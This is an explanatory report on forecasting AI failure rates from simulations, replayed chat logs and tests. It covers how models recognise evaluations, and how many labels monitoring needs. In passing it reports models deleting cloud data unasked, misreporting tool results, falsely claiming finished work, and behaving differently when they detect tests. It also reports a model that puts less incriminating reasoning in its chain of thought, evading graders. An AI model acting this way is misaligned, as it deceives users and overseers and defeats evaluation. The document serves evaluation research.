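Realism was tested by showing a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all four kinds.

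A simulation's failure rates can be wrong even if a judge cannot tell its endings from real ones. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 endings in live use and in 2 of 100,000 in the simulation, a judge could compare thousands of pairs without seeing it once. Replaying a model on its own tasks is a more direct test because it compares the rates themselves, which are what the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of its rates in real internal use, though the error bars were fairly wide.

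OpenAI has used simulated tools for two later models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The simulation suggested that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI began using Sol internally, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

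OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for such serious behaviour than Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the result is better evidence of risk inside the company than outside it. The flags also depend on the chain of thought, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. OpenAI could estimate how much by having people grade a sample of both models' actions without reading the reasoning.

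## Public chat logs and recognisable tests as substitutes for real use

Only the company that runs a chatbot can replay its users' latest conversations. Outsiders have to use public conversations or write their own tests, and each lacks a condition found in real use. Conversations in WildChat rarely involve tools, and conventional tests contain almost no cases that a model would mistake for real use. Reweighting cannot correct for either gap because the substitutes don't overlap enough with real use on these conditions.

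### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

Seegmiller and Preum compared wording across periods and places in WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in live use.

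The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would probably have been more accurate than the one based on WildChat. Based on OpenAI's published rates, it would have been off by an average factor of about 1.8. But outsiders rarely know a model's failure rates in real use, and without them WildChat may be the best evidence available.

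These figures come from the paper by Williams and colleagues. In a blog post published alongside it, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two models, o3 and GPT-5, and got slightly different numbers. For misaligned behaviour, the average error is 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the post. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, and hiding it from the grader raised these errors to 3.1 and 4.0. The increase in the paper could be due to chance.

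Six of the post's 19 categories are closely tied to tools and longer tasks, including misstating what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. This seems inconsistent with an average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, because the six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. The 3.6 is probably a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme values, while the 37 probably compares arithmetic means, which a few very large errors can dominate. If so, some forecasts for these categories were very far off, but the typical one was much closer.

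### Which differences between old and new conversations matter

Sheahan and Carroll ran the models on WildChat with the same software that served live users, so a conversation's age could affect a reply only through its content. A request for a hateful joke was much the same in 2023 as in 2026, and whether GPT-5.4 writes the joke depends mainly on the request and the model. The modest errors for ordinary chat failures suggest that the year, the user's style and the older model's earlier replies are weak effect modifiers.

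Part of the agreement between forecasts and live rates is easy to achieve, because the rates span four orders of magnitude and some failures are far more common than others in any collection of chats. A harder test is whether, within one category, failure rates from the WildChat replay rank the models in the same order as live rates. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so the replay picked up differences between models, though imperfectly.

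Failures that involve tools require a conversation that gives the model a reason to use one. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Calculator hacking is an exception. GPT-5.1, using a browser provided by newer software, did it about as often on WildChat as in live use, presumably because people were already asking chatbots to do arithmetic in 2023.

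Suppose that 20% of live conversations call for tools but only 0.1% of the old ones do, and that a model misreports a tool's result in 1% of such conversations. The live failure rate is then 200 per 100,000 conversations. A sample of 100,000 old conversations would contain 100 that call for tools and, on average, one failure. Reweighting would count each of those 100 conversations 200 times, so the forecast would be 0, 200 or 400 per 100,000 if the sample contained no failures, one or two. It would contain none about 37% of the time. If no old conversation called for tools, reweighting could not account for these failures.

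The forecast errors would probably be larger for coding agents. Sheahan and Carroll checked their forecasts against ChatGPT, where people use tools much less than in Codex. They propose that companies help build public collections of long, tool-using conversations and check them against private data.

Public conversations may be better suited to comparing companies' models than to forecasting failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Ranking these models is a much easier task than the one with the 63.9% success rate, which compared similar models on one category at a time.

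Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret the agreement. WildChat may reveal tendencies that also matter in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### How often models recognise tests

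Unlike public chat logs, conventional tests can be written to include tools, long tasks and rare dangers, but the model may recognise that the situation is artificial. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, comparing its live conversations with tests of mathematics, coding and misaligned behaviour. A second copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought for signs that it was thinking about being tested or supervised.

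| Sign of recognition | Conventional tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how it is being supervised or graded | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in live use came mostly from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. If recognition is equally common in replay and live use for each kind of request, it doesn't need to be measured, even if it changes behaviour.

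Other models can recognise tests too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that its predecessor mistook for real use.

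The judgement also depends on which model wrote the replies. All the judges, including OpenAI's and Google's models, found real conversations with Claude models more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models. On average, they labelled 41% of the real conversations with Claude as tests, 53% of those with GPT and 60% of those with Gemini. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference. An evaluator who compares tests with real conversations from a different company's model could mistake a difference in style for a difference in realism.

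Format also complicates the measurement. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, respond overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. Real use can have the same format, as when a student pastes an exam question into a chatbot.

### When recognition changes the failure rate

Recognition is an effect modifier only if the model fails more or less often on the same kind of request when it takes the request for a test. If it behaves the same either way, the failure rate carries over to live use even if the model recognises every test. As with users' traits, the error within a request type is the size of the effect multiplied by the difference between how often the model takes requests for tests during testing and how often it does so in live use.

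Suppose the chatbot fails on 6% of medical requests in tests, and recognising a test lowers its failure probability by 3 percentage points. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of live requests for tests, its live failure rate is 6 + 3 × (0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 8.8%.

The 99% is probably too high, because the detector was asked to decide whether it was looking at a test. A model answering a medical question may never make that judgement. Li and colleagues therefore treat a model's performance when asked directly as an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted. If the chatbot detected only 25% of tests and classified no live requests as tests, the live rate would be 6.75%.

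Visible reasoning gives a lower limit on how often models notice tests, since a model may notice one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In every model, some part of the internal activity distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test of honesty contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs contained such a sign.

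In studies from 2025 and 2026, some models behaved differently when they recognised a test, and the change varied between models and kinds of failure. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that some reasoning models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem unlikely. Recognition can therefore lead a test to overstate a model's failure rate as well as understate it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the effects of recognition as varying in both size and direction between models.

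Much of this evidence comes from steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it writes to make it more or less inclined to treat the situation as a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness made it misbehave more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the same kind of steering made that model more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. That model's test results for misuse would therefore need more correction than its results for deception.

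Steering may also do more than remove awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering degraded the models' output, and one model returned empty replies. A rise in failures after steering could therefore come partly from this damage. A paired test avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged and rewording the request, for example by replacing an exam-style prompt with a natural message that asks for the same thing. But this changes only the cues the evaluator has thought of.

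A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to measure the effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show how large that effect is. Evaluators who cannot measure it may have to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

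Reweighting cannot help here, because the detector classified at most 1.1% of conventional test transcripts as real use, and those few may be unusual in other ways. The evaluator has to obtain cases that the model classifies as real use, for example by replaying conversations.

### Whether open-ended use has a target distribution

Every calculation so far has assumed that the target population has a definite mix of requests, even if nobody knows it yet. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that this assumption needs its own justification for open-ended use of a language model. What people type depends on the model's earlier answers, the interface and the work they are doing, and past conversations alone do not show how these factors will shape later ones. An average benchmark score therefore guarantees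 nothing about real use.

The difficulty shows up in a conversation with just two user messages:

P(conversation) = P(first message) × P(reply given first message) × P(second message given both)

The model determines the middle factor, so a new model changes which second messages people send. The mix of conversations therefore always depends on the model. If a new chatbot gives vaguer medical advice, for example, more people will ask a follow-up question, and the share of medical requests will rise.

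Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and let some of the participants consult a language model. Those participants identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users omitted important information, and the models sometimes misunderstood what users wrote. A test that gives the model a complete description of each case leaves out the incomplete descriptions that real users write, which is another failure of overlap.

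The target mix does depend on the model, as the objection holds, but a forecast can still work if the mix changes little or predictably from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in conversations shifted each category's replayed rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. A release that adds a new tool could change the mix much more, and the objection would still fully apply in that case.

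Some conclusions also need no target distribution. An overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each kind of request, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. In the two-language example, the chatbot's lowest failure rate is 1%, on coding requests in the first language, and its highest is 18%, on medical requests in the second, so its overall rate lies between 1% and 18% for any mix of requests. This holds only if the categories capture the effect modifiers, and the range is too wide to be very useful.

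Mukundan and colleagues propose a remedy that would narrow this range. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers, with evidence that the tests match those boundaries. If the developer claims a failure rate for first-language requests only, the range shrinks to between 1% and 6%. Each boundary holds one possible effect modifier fixed, but the claim then doesn't cover use outside that boundary. Mukundan and colleagues accept that the distribution of inputs may be defensible for a narrow enough workflow, such as summarising one hospital's discharge notes.

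A test can satisfy every listed boundary and still be recognisable as a test, so the claim should also state how realistic the test was. Some boundaries are also harder to enforce than others. Developers can disable a tool or fix the model version, but they cannot easily stop people from asking a coding assistant about chest pain, so Mukundan and colleagues also call for monitoring after release.

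The stated limits of an estimate also have to fit any later claim built on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two sound inferences may not form a sound chain. Suppose an outside evaluator uses WildChat to forecast how often a model gives harmful advice in ChatGPT, and a hospital has separate evidence that its nurses catch most of the harmful advice from its own assistant. The hospital cannot multiply the forecast rate by the share its nurses miss to estimate how much harmful advice reaches patients. Its assistant may use the same model, but it has different instructions and users, and the harmful advice its nurses caught may be easier to spot than the harmful advice in ChatGPT. The hospital needs a sample of its own assistant's answers to connect the two.

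## Detecting each kind of shift and how many labels it takes

A hospital that wants to know its assistant's failure rate has to pay people to judge a sample of the answers. These judgements, or labels, are the main cost of finding out whether the rate has changed. A developer can detect a change in the mix of requests from the requests alone, but detecting a change in the conditional failure probability requires labels, and can require hundreds of thousands of them when failures are rare.

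### What unlabelled requests can show

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort short requests by what the user wants. Each classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on labelled data so that at least 90% of answers would be correct. Any answer to an out-of-scope request, meaning one that fits none of the categories, is wrong. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test set.

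When the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30% and kept the old threshold, only 75.3% of the answers were correct. They then reweighted the calibration data to match the new mix and reset the threshold. With the exact weights, 93.5% of the answers were correct, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a second model, it answered 68.7% of requests, but 86.7% of the answers were correct, which was below the target.

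A developer can estimate the out-of-scope share without labelling any new requests. Suppose a filter flags 90% of out-of-scope requests and 5% of the others, and that it flags 30.5% of this month's requests. If p is the out-of-scope share, then:

0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.305

This gives p = 30%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends a general version of this method. The method works only if the filter still flags each kind of request at the same rate as in testing.

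Priye and colleagues also simulated a conditional shift by leaving the requests unchanged and turning some of the confident, correct answers into errors. Every weight was 1, so reweighting could not help. When they converted 5% of these answers and reset the threshold with new labels, 91.3% of the classifier's answers were correct, but it answered only 51.7% of requests. When they converted 10%, no threshold passed the test and the classifier stopped answering.

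In the same study, a monitor that labeled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would add only two or three errors among them.

No amount of unlabelled data would have revealed this shift. If the requests and the system's answers have the same distribution before and after the change, any alarm calculated from them goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

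Some monitors can detect falling accuracy without labels, but only when the inputs have changed too. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026) built one for models that make predictions from tables of data. It retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still giving the right answers on labelled reference cases. This is harder when the new batch resembles the reference cases, so unusually small errors on the reference cases suggest that the inputs have changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) likewise defines the failure it aims to detect as one where the inputs have changed and the model does worse on them.

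Simpler tests for changed inputs also flag harmless changes. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, a statistically detectable shift does not always make a system less safe. For the chatbot, a rise in requests sent at night would trigger such a test without affecting the failure rate for any type of request.

If the chatbot hasn't changed, a conditional shift within a request type often leaves traces in the requests, as the second language did in the new country. Unlabelled requests can therefore suggest which variables to investigate, but the developer needs labels to measure their effects.

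### How many labels reveal a doubling

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a variable doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and labels n requests with the variable and n without it. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of:

square root of [(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. Chance moves the measured gap above or below the true one, so for an 80% chance of detection the true gap must exceed this threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

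n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 1% and 2%, the bracket is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300.

| Failure rates compared | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

When failures are rare, the formula simplifies to about 23.5 / p₁. The developer therefore needs about 24 failures in one group and 47 in the other, however rare failures are, and most of the labeled answers turn out to be fine. If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer, the labels in the last row of the table would take about eight years of full-time work.

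If the developer already knows the old rate precisely, the new group needs only about 980 labels for the 1% case and 99,000 for the rarest case. Asking the same questions with and without the variable, as in the paired tests of users' traits, can also reduce the number of labels needed.

Detecting a change in the request mix requires a similar calculation but no human judgement, because software can sort requests by type. Detecting a rise in medical requests from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 requests from each period.

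An automatic grader makes hundreds of thousands of labels affordable, but its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000. True failure rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 then appear as about 11 and 12 in 10,000, and detecting the difference takes about 1.8 million labels per group instead of 235,000. Even with a perfect grader, OpenAI would need about 1.2 million replies from each model to detect a doubling in its rarest category, which occurs about twice in 100,000 replies. It sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4.

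Dividing requests into more types increases the number of labels needed. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labelled answers a developer needs for an 80% chance of certifying that a group's failure rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 labels. With fifty groups, each needs 450 because the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, which makes 22,500 in total. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. The number of labels per group therefore depends far more on how close the true rate is to the limit than on how many groups there are.

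### Oversampling suspicious requests

A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by oversampling requests that are likely to fail and then reweighting the results, as OpenAI's researchers suggest for rare failures. The developer knows these weights exactly because they chose the sampling rates, but they usually have to estimate the weights for a new population.

The number of labels saved depends on how many failures the selection method misses. Suppose a filter flags 1% of requests, and the developer wants to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000 requests and divides the labels between flagged and unflagged requests as efficiently as possible.

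| Share of failures among flagged requests | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|
| No filter | about 235,000 |
| 80% | about 67,000 |
| 95% | about 24,000 |
| 100% | about 2,300 |

With a perfect filter, the flagged requests fail 1% of the time before the doubling and 2% after, so detecting it takes as many labels as in the ordinary 1% case. If the filter misses a fifth of the failures, about five sixths of the labels must go to unflagged requests. Each failure found there represents many others, so finding a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably.

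If the developer labeled only requests flagged by the 80% filter, about 2,900 labels per group would be enough to detect a doubling among them. But the developer would learn nothing about failures the filter misses, which may be the ones that are increasing. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes a similar point about checking labels that a language model has assigned to records, where the usual practice of checking only flagged records misses the errors that cause the most bias.

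The same paper suggests a safeguard for groups in which a small pilot found no errors. Assuming an error rate of zero would leave such a group with almost no further labels, so the paper uses the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit on the rate at 3 divided by the number of answers checked. If 1,000 unflagged answers contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, far above the 1 in 10,000 the developer is looking for.

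Results with real classifiers vary. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that favours cases on which the classifier seems unsure and also spreads the sample across groups. On handwritten digits, where the classifier's error rate was 0.99%, 100 labels chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as 900 chosen at random. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring uncertain cases without using groups did slightly worse than random selection, because the score used to choose cases was a poor guide to errors. Also spreading the sample across groups made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random selection.

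Oversampling reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of requests. Even with the perfect filter, the developer needs about 230,000 requests to find 2,300 flagged ones. To reduce model runs too, researchers have to make failures more frequent. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to pick out partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and spends more of the sampling budget on them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often. In one illustration, 1,024 runs produced 124 failures. The researchers can then reweight each failure by how likely the original model was to write it. But this method cannot count kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces, and its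 estimate is unreliable if a few failures get most of the weight.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. To determine when a developer can stop testing, they put an upper limit on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen. They treated these sessions as the whole population so they could calculate the true probability and compare it with the limit.

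In one experiment, researchers drew each short session twice as often as each long one, because short sessions are quicker to review. To correct for this, they gave short sessions a weight of about 0.75 and long ones about 1.5. In 98.0% of 1,000 simulated trials, the limit stayed above the true probability throughout 3,000 draws, compared with 97.3% without oversampling and a target of 95%. The correction worked, but testing took 100 to 200 more sessions on average. Oversampling gives more precise results for the same number of labels only if it favours cases that are likely to fail, and the researchers had favoured short ones.

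Li and colleagues also tried a cheaper judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which agreed with the reference labels 81.6% of the time. They corrected for its mistakes by checking a random tenth of the sessions against reference labels. To show that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%, this method needed 896 reference labels and 8,943 sessions, instead of 3,045 of each. It is worthwhile if labels cost much more than sessions. The 10% limit covers only kinds of failure not seen before, so it would not change if a familiar failure became ten times as common.

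In both experiments, the sample came from the population the result was meant to describe. Corrected oversampling reduces the number of labels needed to measure a rate in that population, but it does not estimate the rate in a different population.

### Using cheap signals for each request type

A developer can also use automatic signals, such as a language model's grades, without treating them as labels. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, do this separately for each type of question. Suppose the chatbot has answered 2,000 medical requests and experts have judged a random 100 of them, finding 8 failures. An automatic judge flags 12% of those 100 but only 10% of all 2,000, so the 100 were probably a little harder than average. The adjusted estimate is:

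8% − b × (12% − 10%)

With b = 0.5, this gives 7%. The value of b measures how closely the judge's flags follow real failures. A poor choice of b makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the 100 requests are a random sample and the bracket averages zero over many such samples. For the same reason, a judge that is too strict or too lenient does not bias the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues combined six signals, including grades, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. Across eight benchmarks and three models, their method was about 5.5 times as efficient as expert labels alone, compared with 2.6 times for the best rival method. They measured accuracy against each model's score on the same 500 questions. Those questions are themselves a sample, so the gain would be smaller for a wider population, and with 100 of the 500 labelled it could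 not exceed a factor of 5. They also worked out a version that reweights the result to a new mix of questions, but did not test it on real data.

These signals help much less with rare failures. If the judge's flags explain a fraction R² of the variation in outcomes, and only a small part of the answers have labels, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of about 1 / (1 − R²). The filter that flags 1% of requests and catches 80% of failures has an R² of about 0.006 when failures occur once in 10,000 requests, because almost none of the requests it flags lead to failures. Using the filter this way would save less than 1% of the labels, but using it to choose which requests to label reduces the number needed from 235,000 to 67,000.

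*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a related idea after release. It uses a machine judge to label most of the traffic and a small number of true labels in each round to correct the judge's bias. The true labels are necessary because the judge's error rate may differ in the new population.

### Testing whether a grouping matters

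Before collecting labels for every request type, a developer can check whether a proposed grouping separates failure rates. One way is to shuffle the group names among the test requests many times and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Among the chatbot's 2,000 medical requests, 20 of the 1,000 dosage lookups and 100 of the 1,000 triage questions failed. Shuffling would put about 60 failures in each group, give or take 5, so it would almost never produce a split of 20 and 100.

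Finding that one grouping makes no difference is weak evidence about other groupings. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) studied 1,319 school mathematics problems, for which one model wrote two answers and a second model chose between them. Changing the mix of short and long questions, measured in characters, changed the predicted final accuracy by only 0.47 percentage points, less than the 2 to 3 points expected from chance. But when questions were grouped by number of sentences, the first model's accuracy was 77.7% on those with one to three sentences and 53.7% on those with six or more.

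Reitich chose sentence count after looking at six features, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but the gap is about 5 times its standard error, too large for that choice to explain. Questions of six or more sentences make up 10% of the collection. If they made up half of a new population, and the other questions kept their relative proportions, the first model's failure rate would rise from 28% to about 36%.

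The length groups were also small, with about 260 questions each. By the sample-size formula, a comparison of two groups that size with failure rates near 28% would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. As with users' traits, a developer who wants to drop a variable needs an equivalence test with enough labels.

A useful grouping can also seem useless until the mix changes. Another of Reitich's experiments grouped arithmetic problems into five levels of complexity. With an equal mix of levels, the average error was 0.8 points whether or not the predictions used the level, partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. When all the weight went to a single level, the average error was 7.1 points for predictions that ignored the level and 3.8 for those that used it. An accurate overall forecast for the old mix therefore does not show that the grouping is unnecessary,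 so a developer should compare failure rates group by group.

Tasks can also be grouped by which models fail on them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 benchmark tasks mainly in this way, using results from 18 models, and found that the groups organised failures better than the wording of the tasks did. The better evidence for the groups comes from testing them on a model left out of the grouping. Predictions of which groups that model would find hard, based on the most similar other model, scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.74 for a simple majority vote. The groups also fitted the real results better than any of 1,000 versions in which Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks. This is weaker evidence because Saban formed the groups from the real results and did not form new ones after each shuffle.

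Groups like these are hard to use in a forecast because a new request does not show which models would fail on it. The developer would have to run several models on a sample of the target's requests and grade their answers, or train a classifier to guess each request's group from its text. The classifier's mistakes would then affect the estimated mix of groups.
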